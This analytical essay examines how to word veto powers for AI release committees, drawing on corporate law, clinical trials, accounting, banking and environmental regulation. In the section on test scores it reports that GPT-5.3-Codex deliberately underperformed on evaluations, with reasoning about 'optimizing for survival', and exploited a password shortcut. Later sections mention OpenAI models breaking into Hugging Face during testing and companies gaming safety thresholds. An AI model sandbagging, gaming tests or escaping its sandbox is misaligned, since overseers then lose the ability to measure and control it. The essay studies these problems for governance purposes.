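Finding the weak step in a safety argument matters only if the launch then waits, which depends on procedure. The written rules must specify that the company needs the committee's approval, what the company has to hand over, how long the committee may take, and who can overrule the committee. Supporters of a third view want exact wording for all of this and would leave only the grounds for a refusal partly open.

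The economics of drafting favours rules for recurring questions, which is a decent argument for defining procedures exactly and leaving the grounds for a veto open. Every launch raises the same questions about who votes, on the basis of which documents and by what date, while the dangers differ from one model to the next. Outsiders can also check procedure without expertise, since anyone with the records can see whether the committee signed before the launch.

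Clear procedures may also protect the people who raise concerns. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that well-defined internal procedures are part of "an essential safety mechanism", and that their former colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is". They are in dispute with the company, so this is one side's account. But employees who can't tell which warnings might get them fired will probably give fewer warnings.

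### Six devices

A mixed veto usually includes a few mandatory triggers, such as the 60% limit in the threshold wording. The committee has to refuse if the score is above the limit, but a score below it only avoids that one automatic refusal, and the committee still has to consider everything else.

For everything else, the committee has a residual power to refuse on unlisted grounds. A drafter can limit this power to severe harms, or require more votes to use it, without naming each harm in advance.

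A presumption against release puts the burden of proof on the company, which typically has to meet it with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie such a case to a particular deployment context. An argument that a model is safe with a dozen vetted customers, for example, does little to support a public launch.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable. So a presumption can keep the judgement wording's open standard and change only who has to meet it.

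That change can matter a lot, even when the trigger is a number. Suppose the company has to show, with the usual 95% range, that a model's true success rate on hacking tasks is below 60%. With 100 tasks, the range extends about 10 points either side of the score, so the model can complete at most 50. With 400 tasks the range is only about 5 points either side, and a score of 55% is low enough. The presumption makes the limit stricter than it looks and gives the company a reason to run more tests. (This assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the hacking the committee cares about.)

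A default hold covers the case where the committee hasn't reached a view. Like a right to approve, it makes the launch wait for the committee's signature, so the drafter has to stop the committee from delaying the launch forever by doing nothing. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would defeat the hold's purpose. Passing an overdue decision to the full board, with the hold still in place, is safer.

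Written reasons make later decisions easier to predict. If the committee refuses a model because the testers saw only summaries of its behaviour, the next team knows to supply the full records. Such precedents will build up slowly at a company with six launches a year, and the first few may be mistakes. The committee therefore needs to be able to depart from them, provided it explains why.

Finally, thresholds can have expiry dates. OpenAI uses a milder measure, periodic review. It formally assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. An outdated limit that is only subject to review stays in force until someone changes it, whereas one with an expiry date lapses automatically. The clause therefore has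 to specify what replaces an expired limit, or management can get rid of the limit by waiting.

### A committee that could only say no

Delaware courts have decades of experience with committees that review deals their own company's owners want. Typically, a controlling shareholder proposes to sell something to the company. Because the controller is on both sides, the board forms a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal. If other shareholders sue, the controller normally has to prove that the deal was entirely fair, but an effective committee can shift the burden of proof to those shareholders.

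The committee stands in for an independent buyer, who can refuse a deal, so courts ask whether the committee could have refused this one. If the controller could have completed it anyway, the committee's consent is poor evidence that the terms were fair.

But the power to refuse may not be enough. In February 2004 the mining group Grupo Mexico, which held 54% of Southern Peru Copper, proposed that Southern Peru buy a Mexican mining company called Minera. Grupo Mexico owned nearly all of Minera and wanted about $3.05 billion in new Southern Peru shares for it. Southern Peru's board appointed a committee of four directors. The board's resolution gave the committee the "duty and sole purpose" of evaluating the deal, but no express power to negotiate or look for alternatives, according to the judge's opinion in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Strine,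 2011).

The committee hired a well-regarded law firm, a mining consultant and Goldman Sachs, and its work took eight months. In June Goldman reported that Southern Peru would give shares worth $3.1 billion and get a company worth at most $1.7 billion.

The committee found a way to make the two numbers look closer instead of refusing. Goldman used a forecast of Southern Peru's cash flows to value the company at $2.06 billion, about $1.1 billion less than its stock market price. One member testified that this had "somewhat comforted" the committee. If Southern Peru's shares were worth less than their market price, paying with them seemed less extravagant. But Southern Peru could have sold those shares for their full market price in cash. As Strine points out, a committee that thought its own company overpriced could have asked Grupo Mexico to buy Southern Peru instead.

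In October the committee approved a payment in shares worth $3.1 billion, about what Grupo Mexico had first asked for. By the time the deal closed, the shares were worth $3.75 billion. The committee could have withdrawn its recommendation as the price rose, but it didn't.

The court awarded $1.263 billion in damages, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corp. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011). National Law Review's *When a Special Committee Is Not So Special* reports that Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in August 2012, and that by then the defendants had to pay more than $2 billion.

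Strine blamed the mandate in part. Because the committee had the power only to evaluate, it "put itself in a world" with one option, and could either make the controller's deal work or say no. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the committee evidently felt free to bargain a little when it made a counteroffer of 52 million shares. Strine also blamed the deference that even well-meaning directors often show a controller, which Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011) quotes as a "controlled mindset".

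Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery awards $1.2 billion under entire fairness standard* advises letting a committee reject any proposal, negotiate all the terms and consider alternatives. A release committee would then have the right to ask for a smaller launch, a later one or better safeguards. A committee that can only approve or refuse may focus on finding a reason to approve.

The case also shows how precedents make an open standard more specific. The phrase "entire fairness" gives little guidance by itself, and lawyers learn what it requires from the courts' written reasons. Strine ruled on 14 October 2011, and within ten days both Richards, Layton & Finger and Sullivan & Cromwell had published explanations of the ruling.

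An AI company can copy the committee more easily than it can copy the court's review. Cleary Gottlieb's *Special Committee Review After Southern Peru Copper* explains that Strine looked at "the substance, and efficacy" of the negotiations, as well as the committee's membership and mandate, to decide who bears the burden of proof. Few release committees expect a judge to read their minutes and award billion-dollar damages for a bad decision.

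### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers also combine exact procedures with open grounds, but they use more numbers. In many trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and advises whether to stop early. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial plans should contain, recommends stating the committee's membership, role and independence, who will see the interim results, and who makes the final decision to stop.

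The researchers usually choose a stopping boundary in advance, because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. By the usual standard, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If the committee applies that standard at five points during the trial, the chance rises to about 14%.

The O'Brien-Fleming method deals with this by requiring very strong evidence early. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the boundary at each look as a constant divided by the square root of the information so far. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the boundary at look k is z = 2.04 × √(5/k), where z is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard errors. The p-value is the probability that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large at a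 single look.

| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The alternative Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. A treatment that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 therefore passes under O'Brien-Fleming but fails under Pocock, so even with exact methods, the result depends on which one someone chose.

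Committees generally treat these boundaries as guidelines. One example plan in the SPIRIT guideline lets the trial continue even after the results cross a boundary. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* describes an intensive care trial with a sequence of checks. If deaths differed between the groups with a p-value below 0.017, the statistician adjusted for how ill the patients had been at the start. If the difference remained, the committee learned which group was which and had to consider whether to recommend stopping, but the decision on what to recommend was left to its members.

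In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy, the committee recommended stopping one of the trials in 2002 after breast cancer cases crossed the study's boundary for harm. The committee also had a combined index of outcomes, which suggested that the risks exceeded the benefits.

A committee can also recommend something that no boundary covers. *Impact on postpartum hemorrhage of prophylactic administration of oxytocin 10 IU* describes a trial in Ghana of a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after home births. The committee and the researchers had agreed on O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for stopping if the drug clearly worked. When the researchers had recruited about 47% of the planned women, the committee advised them to continue and to enlarge the trial as far as their resources allowed. They continued and got approval for a sample of 1,850 women.

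Most of these committees only advise, so they don't have a veto in the strict sense, but the override procedure in the intensive care trial is worth copying. The researchers running the trial could reject advice to stop, though the ethics committee would then hear about it. Similarly, if management wanted to overrule a release committee's refusal, the refusal could go to someone outside management.

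The statistics transfer less well, because trial committees count the same events in two comparable groups of patients, and a company about to release a new model has no second group. A trial also continues unless someone stops it, whereas a model isn't released until someone decides to release it.

### Two designs for AI developers

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sketches a safety board for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Congress would give the board binding authority, mainly over the training of larger models and what research the project may use its newest models for.

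Technical teams would have to present a safety case before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before giving a model more access. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, for example, four members would have to approve, so any two could hold up the project. Some dangerous capabilities would also trigger an automatic halt.

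In an emergency, however, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. This division seems sensible, because an hour's pause does little harm and the person who first notices a problem may be junior.

The board would judge only technical safety. Others would decide how to use the models strategically and whether to negotiate with rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes in a footnote that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy, since worry about a rival can change how much risk the board accepts. People could therefore argue about what even a carefully limited remit covers, as they can about OpenAI's undefined "safety and security".

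In its September 2026 guidelines, which are closer to practice, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI systems are too unpredictable for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The procedure is fairly exact. According to Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including research heads, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents. If a new problem might invalidate the case,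 a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

Reviewers are much more likely to stop a flawed run if each of them has a veto. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If one objection is enough to stop the run, the chance that they stop it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If three of the four must object, it is about 8%. Single vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe runs, single vetoes stop about 19% of them.

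These sums assume that the reviewers decide independently, which is doubtful when they all work for the same chief executive. All the reviewers Bu lists are senior managers, so OpenAI has divided the power to stop training among managers instead of giving an outside body a veto over them. The guidelines are also about training, so they don't settle who can stop a release.

OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), on ai-today.org, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold in a series. OpenAI left the exact threshold open.

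### The sample clause in mixed form

The two sample clauses from the first section can be combined with these devices. The result is also invented, and it assumes a committee of five.

> **Mixed wording**
>
> 1. The company may not release a model until a majority of the committee approves in writing. At least 30 days before the planned release, management must submit a safety case, the full test results and a dissenting report by staff outside the project.
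> 2. The committee must refuse general release of a model that completes more than 60% of a named set of hacking tasks unaided.
> 3. The committee may refuse any other release, or approve a narrower one, if the company hasn't satisfied the committee that the risk of severe harm is acceptable.
> 4. The committee must give written reasons, and must follow its earlier decisions or explain why it doesn't.
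> 5. Only the full board may reverse the committee, by a two-thirds vote with published reasons. If the committee hasn't decided within 60 days, the board decides by the same vote, and the release waits until it does.
> 6. The task list and the 60% limit expire after a year. After that, no model may go on general release until the committee adopts new ones.

Now suppose a company plans to launch a model tomorrow. The model completed 57 of 100 hacking tasks, but a tester reading the records notices that it often stopped once it identified a task as a test. Two of the five committee members think this makes the score nearly meaningless, two are satisfied, and the fifth hasn't finished reading the file.

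Under the threshold wording, the launch goes ahead because 57 is below 60 and the committee has no other power. Under the judgement wording, the committee could block it, but two of five members aren't a majority, so the launch goes ahead here too unless they persuade a colleague overnight.

Under the mixed wording, the two satisfied members need a third vote to approve the launch, so the launch is delayed. A majority might agree to let a few vetted security firms use the model while the company repeats the tests with a method that gets the model's full effort. If the model completes 71 tasks, the second paragraph bars general release. If it completes 57 again, the committee will probably approve, and the company will have lost several weeks to a false alarm.

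A more alert committee could also have stopped the launch under the judgement wording. The mixed clause helps most when the members are divided or late.

### Do the two halves undermine each other?

A company that has worked hard to keep its model below 60% may feel cheated when the committee refuses anyway. The critics say that if the committee can always find another reason to refuse, staying below the limit guarantees nothing, and the mixed clause has the same effect as the judgement wording but requires more paperwork.

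The limit still binds the committee in one direction, because it can't approve general release above 60% however hard management pushes. That is the direction that matters if the committee is timid. The company also gets written reasons and can appeal to the board. A drafter who wanted to protect the company further could require four votes for a refusal on unlisted grounds, or make such refusals lapse after two months. But these limits would weaken the committee most when it faces a danger nobody had foreseen. Open grounds also make it harder for the company to plan, at least until the committee has decided enough cases to be predictable.

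Other critics expect people to rely on the list instead of using their discretion. Once a clause names a 60% limit, people may treat 59% as a pass. Southern Peru's committee is some evidence for this, because its members mostly kept to their short list of duties, although nobody had forbidden them to do more.

Adding "this list is not complete" does no harm but probably achieves little. Requiring positive approval even for models below the limit, and assigning someone to write the dissenting report, should help more. But a committee can still approve a proposal after hearing the case against it, as Southern Peru's did in October after Goldman told it in June that the price was far too high.

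An assertive committee might interpret its residual power too broadly, and a timid one might use the list as an excuse not to act, but the same committee is unlikely to do both. Which problem a company should worry about depends mostly on who appoints the members. At most AI companies, that is management or a board that works closely with it, so timidity seems the more likely problem. Mandatory triggers and a default hold are the parts of the mixed clause that help most against it.

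Hastings-Woodhouse argues that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and accepts that long pauses would probably follow. A company in a race is unlikely to accept long pauses, so a presumption against release will put its committee under pressure to approve weaker arguments and call them safety cases. Written reasons wouldn't remove that pressure, but they would let the board compare the argument the committee accepted in September with the one it turned down in March.

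## Can precise triggers be gamed, or come too late?

A mandatory trigger protects a timid committee only if the company can't get under the limit without making its model safer. Suppose a model completes 70% of the hacking tasks specified in the threshold, and the company gets under the limit by lowering the score to 55%. The clause has worked if the company did this by training away some of the model's hacking ability, but the company has gamed it if the model is as dangerous as before. A trigger can also fail when nobody games it, because some measurements change only after a problem is well under way.

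### Three ways to get under 60%

A company can change which model it submits, how it runs the test, or how it interprets the clause.

The easiest way to change the model is to split the release. Suppose the set has 100 tasks, half about attacking websites and half about attacking corporate networks, and the company trains a separate model for each half. If each model completes 45 tasks in its own half and 5 in the other, both score 50% and the committee has no duty to stop either, even though a customer who buys both can complete 90 tasks.

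The score also depends on how hard the testers try. They can use a terse prompt or remove tools that a real attacker would have. The number of attempts can also decide the result. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten at every task scores about 10% if it gets a single try at each, but its expected score rises to about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) if one success in 16 tries counts as completing a task. The threshold wording doesn't specify which method to use.

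Finally, the company can argue that the clause doesn't apply, without changing the model or the score. It might open the model to 200,000 customers and call this a "preview" instead of a release. Or it might argue that a model with access to a search engine didn't complete the tasks "unaided".

Some recent launches look a lot like this. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done further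 safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

That suspicion may be wrong, but it hardly matters for Google's promise, because a score that more than doubles is a material increase whichever model produced it.

xAI's limit, that a model should lie less than half the time on an honesty test, was more exact. A week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. According to Gallagher, a later xAI model came in at 49%. xAI may have made that model more honest, or it may have worked on the score until it was just low enough, and outsiders can't tell which from the number.

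### Accountants and exact rules

Researchers have studied this behaviour much more closely in accounting. Under the old American lease rules, a company that rented an aircraft had to report it like a purchase, with the debt on its balance sheet, if the payments were worth at least 90% of the aircraft's value. For a $10 million aircraft, a company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by writing a lease with payments worth $8.9 million, as long as the lease also passed the other tests.

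Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm about clients' attempts to steer their reported profits, and the auditors described 515 attempts. Managers tended to structure transactions around the standard when it was precise, and to rely on a favourable judgement instead when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way.

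So managers found a way to exploit both kinds of standard. The finding about auditors suggests that a number may not strengthen a reviewer's position, because a client who has structured a deal to come in at 89% can also cite the text. However, the survey relied on auditors' memories and covers only the attempts they noticed.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments in which experienced financial executives decided how to report a lease. The facts stayed the same and only the standard varied. Executives were less likely to choose the flattering treatment under the less precise standard. A likely reason is that an executive who relies on loose wording expects auditors, regulators and perhaps a court to question the choice later. If so, the result depends on someone being there to question it.

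*The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) found the opposite risk among tax advisers. When a client stood to gain and the standard was vague, the advisers stretched its wording to justify an aggressive tax position. A second experiment used a strict numerical standard, which left little room to stretch the wording. The advisers instead read the evidence more generously, and were about as aggressive as under the vague standard.

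Nelson's *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* reviews this literature and describes a trade-off in which precision makes a standard clearer and can restrain aggressive reporting but leaves less room for judgement. The tax experiments seem closest to a release committee's position, because someone has to assess uncertain evidence for a company that badly wants one answer. They suggest that if the trigger is a number, people will argue about whether the model really completed task 61 instead of what "unacceptable" means.

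### Bank ratios that moved too late

Bank supervisors have used both discretion and exact triggers, and both have failed. A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures the deposits.

In the 1980s American supervisors had wide discretion over weak banks and preferred to work with managers informally. Banks and savings institutions failed in large numbers. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) puts the losses to the insurance funds at more than $125 billion. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, is the audit agency of the US Congress.)

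GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks, chosen at random from those struggling to meet the minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. It concluded that supervisors should have used stronger measures at 37 of them. Of the 22 banks that rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem, 15 had faced the toughest action available. Of the 20 that did neither, supervisors had held back at 14. This pattern suggests that informal persuasion worked less well than tougher action, though the sample is small and supervisors may have gone easier on banks that were already beyond saving.

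GAO also found that capital was a lagging indicator. Bad loans reduce earnings first, and capital shrinks only after that. Before the date GAO used to pick its sample, examiners had reported serious problems with earnings at 71% of these banks and with loans and other assets at 61%.

GAO therefore proposed "tripwires" for assets, earnings and management as well as capital. Each had a set response that supervisors could waive only with documented reasons. The supervisors agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of a bank's management and wanted to keep their discretion. GAO told Congress that its tripwires would have required action as early as 1985 at the Bank of New England, which failed in January 1991.

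Congress passed a compromise law later that year. One part sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires supervisors to take increasingly severe action as a bank drops through them. Another part covers operations, pay, assets and earnings, where supervisors *may* act if a bank falls short. The law therefore tied mandatory action to capital, which GAO had just found to be a late indicator, and left action on the earlier signs to supervisors' discretion.

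The financial crisis tested the capital rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that triggered the rules and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about the same as at failed banks that had never triggered the rules. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that supervisors had applied the rules properly, which suggests that the trigger itself was at fault.

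The comparison slightly understates the rules' benefit, because it leaves out banks that raised new capital to stay out of the lower categories and survived. Supervisors told GAO that the rules did encourage banks to raise capital. But supervisors' discretion had done no better. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year before they failed, yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the limit. GAO found that other indicators, including loan quality and the bank's ready cash, predicted failure well, and it recommended that supervisors consider adding earlier triggers.

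Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with capital ratios in the top category. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. The ratios did not include such losses, so the mandatory trigger never applied.

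Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as at similar banks. Staff had started preparing an enforcement action in 2022 but hadn't issued it when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

A hacking score from the week before launch could easily come too late in the same way. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing was still unreleased. A company can measure earlier, for instance by testing a half-trained version. OpenAI plans to do this when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose severe risks during development. Early signs are less reliable, so it makes sense to attach a mild response to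 them, such as a review at 30%, and keep the ban for 60%. The review should probably be compulsory, because bank supervisors who were free to act on early signs mostly waited.

### How much a test score tells anyone

Even an honest company may not know its model's score to within 20 points. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually also dropped its older actions. The new settings let it keep its reasoning and work from a condensed record.

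If a safety limit had been set at 25%, the same model would have scored above or below it depending on the test settings. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a test of dangerous abilities, and the researchers had every reason to look for settings that raised the score. A company has less reason to look for them when a high score would mean cancelling a launch.

In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It aims to test with the strongest settings and the best available tools, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. This is a good rule, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI follows it.

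OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model that the company released on 5 February, shows some of the remaining problems. In one test the model had to attack simulated networks in 15 scenarios, and it passed a scenario if at least one of 16 tries succeeded. It passed 12, while its predecessor passed 8. For a test on web applications, OpenAI instead averaged the results of single attempts, and it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical difficulties. Both scoring methods are defensible, since an attacker may need only one success but may also get caught after a few failures. However, nobody should compare the two kinds of score with the same limit.

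The model also found shortcuts. In one scenario it was supposed to recover a password by exploiting faulty encryption, but it read the password out of traffic to a logging service. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model found the intended weakness. The choice of tasks affected the results even more. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time on one set of network attacks and solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.

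A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI reports that Apollo found low overall rates of covert behaviour. Still, a model might lower the score that a release trigger depends on, even if management does nothing to influence it.

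All of these problems except the shortcuts tend to make scores too low. A model can fail a task it is able to do, but it rarely completes a long attack by luck. A score of 71% is therefore fairly good evidence that the model can hack, while 57% is much weaker evidence that it can't. This supports using a limit only to compel refusal, as in the mixed wording, and never to justify approval.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

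The same model prompted the clearest public argument so far about what a trigger's wording means. It was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

For models at that level, the safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include protection against misalignment, where the model itself works against its developers, during "large-scale internal deployment". The table entry for this requirement sets no further condition. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI writes that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing it.

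OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards too. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous", said it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities, and promised to clarify this in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that substitute tests also suggested the model lacked this ability, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

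The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and, by doing so, SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz agreed and added that OpenAI would be in breach even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz argues that a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability should assume the model has it, as OpenAI had just done with hacking.

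The framework's text favors the critics' reading. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with that capability if it is High in *any* tracked category. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if the cybersecurity row already depended on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post written by an outsider before the dispute, also listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, though with the qualifier "probably".

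OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape its developer's control, however well it hacks, so expensive protection against an escape would achieve little.

But the two readings differ more over who has to show that a model is safe than over what counts as safe. One argument that OpenAI accepts as protection against a misaligned model is that the model can't act autonomously. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, but it would first have had to make that argument in a formal safeguards report. On OpenAI's own reading, it needed no report unless somebody found that the model could act autonomously.

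OpenAI would probably have struggled to write such a report, since it conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and wouldn't be adequate for one. The card also contains some evidence of autonomy. The US government's AI testing centre had seen the model still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Sustained work for an expert isn't the same as acting without direction, but it makes "we have no evidence" a weak reason to skip the report.

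Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it misread its own rule in good faith. Either way, the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the wording earlier seems fair, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the launch, when the rule was first due to apply.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. In Fortune in July, Nolan (2026) quoted the Midas Project as saying that the models involved, which had worked alone for days, "clearly" had long-range autonomy. The incident shows how quickly the February judgement could go out of date, though it doesn't prove that judgement wrong, because these were newer models. Not For Private Gain notes that, by OpenAI's account, the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations in question.

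By then OpenAI had also added a phrase to its definition of the Critical level, presumably to make the threshold more exact, but the phrase created another point of dispute. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown security holes "of all severity levels". The Midas Project thought that the models had plainly reached Critical, but admitted that this phrase left room for doubt, because the break-in might not have involved the most severe kinds of hole.

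### Judgement based on management's evidence

A committee with a broad power can deal with some of these tricks. It can treat two half-models as one product, and it can veto a release even if the score is 59%. The broad power doesn't help against a "preview", because the judgement wording also covers only a "release". The committee would also need the power to decide what counts as a release. The SAG has a similar power under OpenAI's framework, since it settles doubtful cases about which models the framework covers.

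Judgement helps much less against weak testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A thorough test exposes 90% of dangerous models, a careless one exposes 30%, and neither raises false alarms. If the model passes the thorough test, the chance of danger falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. If it passes the careless one, the chance is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%. A committee that mistakes the careless test for the thorough one will underestimate the danger about sixfold, and wiser members wouldn't change that. Whoever ran the test therefore holds much of the real authority, even though the committee has the formal authority to refuse.

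The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits this fairly well. The SAG was free to weigh all the evidence and find that the model might be autonomous. But the company that wanted the launch had chosen the substitute tests and also appoints the SAG's members.

Exact wording can help more in the rules for testing than in the limit itself. A veto clause could require testers to use the best tools and settings known at the time, set the number of attempts, and count models sold together as one. It could also require outside testers to run some tasks that the company hasn't seen. The company would find ways around these requirements too, so the committee should have the right to reject any result it doesn't trust and hold the release until someone repeats the test.

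## Do vague mandates lead to too little enforcement?

A committee's right to reject a doubtful test and hold the release matters only if the committee uses it, and critics of broad powers expect that it mostly won't. A body that may stop anything "unacceptable" can always decide that a case isn't bad enough, and nobody can prove it wrong. American environmental law provides the closest thing to an experiment on this, because Congress twice rewrote a mandate that one agency had barely used, and both times the agency became more active.

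### Seven air pollutants in twenty years

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to a level with an "ample margin of safety". The agency had to decide which pollutants to list and how much margin was ample. By 1990 it had set limits for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances.

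That year Congress wrote the list itself. It named 189 substances, told the EPA to regulate the kinds of plant that emitted them, and set deadlines, the last in November 2000. By 2004 the EPA had issued nearly 100 standards covering more than 170 kinds of plant. The two totals count different things, since a single standard for oil refineries can limit dozens of pollutants, but the agency was clearly doing far more than before.

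Congress also changed the deadlines and the test for how strict a limit should be, so the precise list may not deserve all the credit.

Under the old test, the EPA had to decide what level of pollution was safe. Several of the pollutants cause cancer, and scientists often couldn't identify a dose with no risk. In those cases the law, read literally, required zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. (A federal court ruled in 1987 that "safe" didn't mean free of risk, but by then most of the twenty years had passed.) The legal scholar John Dwyer argued in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) that the law's severity helped cause the inaction. An official choosing between shutting down an industry and leaving a pollutant off the list will usually leave it off.

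Under the new test, the EPA based limits on what the cleanest plants were already doing. For existing plants in a large industry, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. Companies could dispute the measurements, but the EPA could set the limit without knowing how much benzene is safe to breathe.

The 1970 law had deadlines too, so deadlines alone can't explain the change. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to finalize it. But the law set no deadline for listing, so the agency could avoid the other deadlines by not listing a pollutant at all. The tight deadlines may well have made things worse by giving the agency a reason not to list pollutants.

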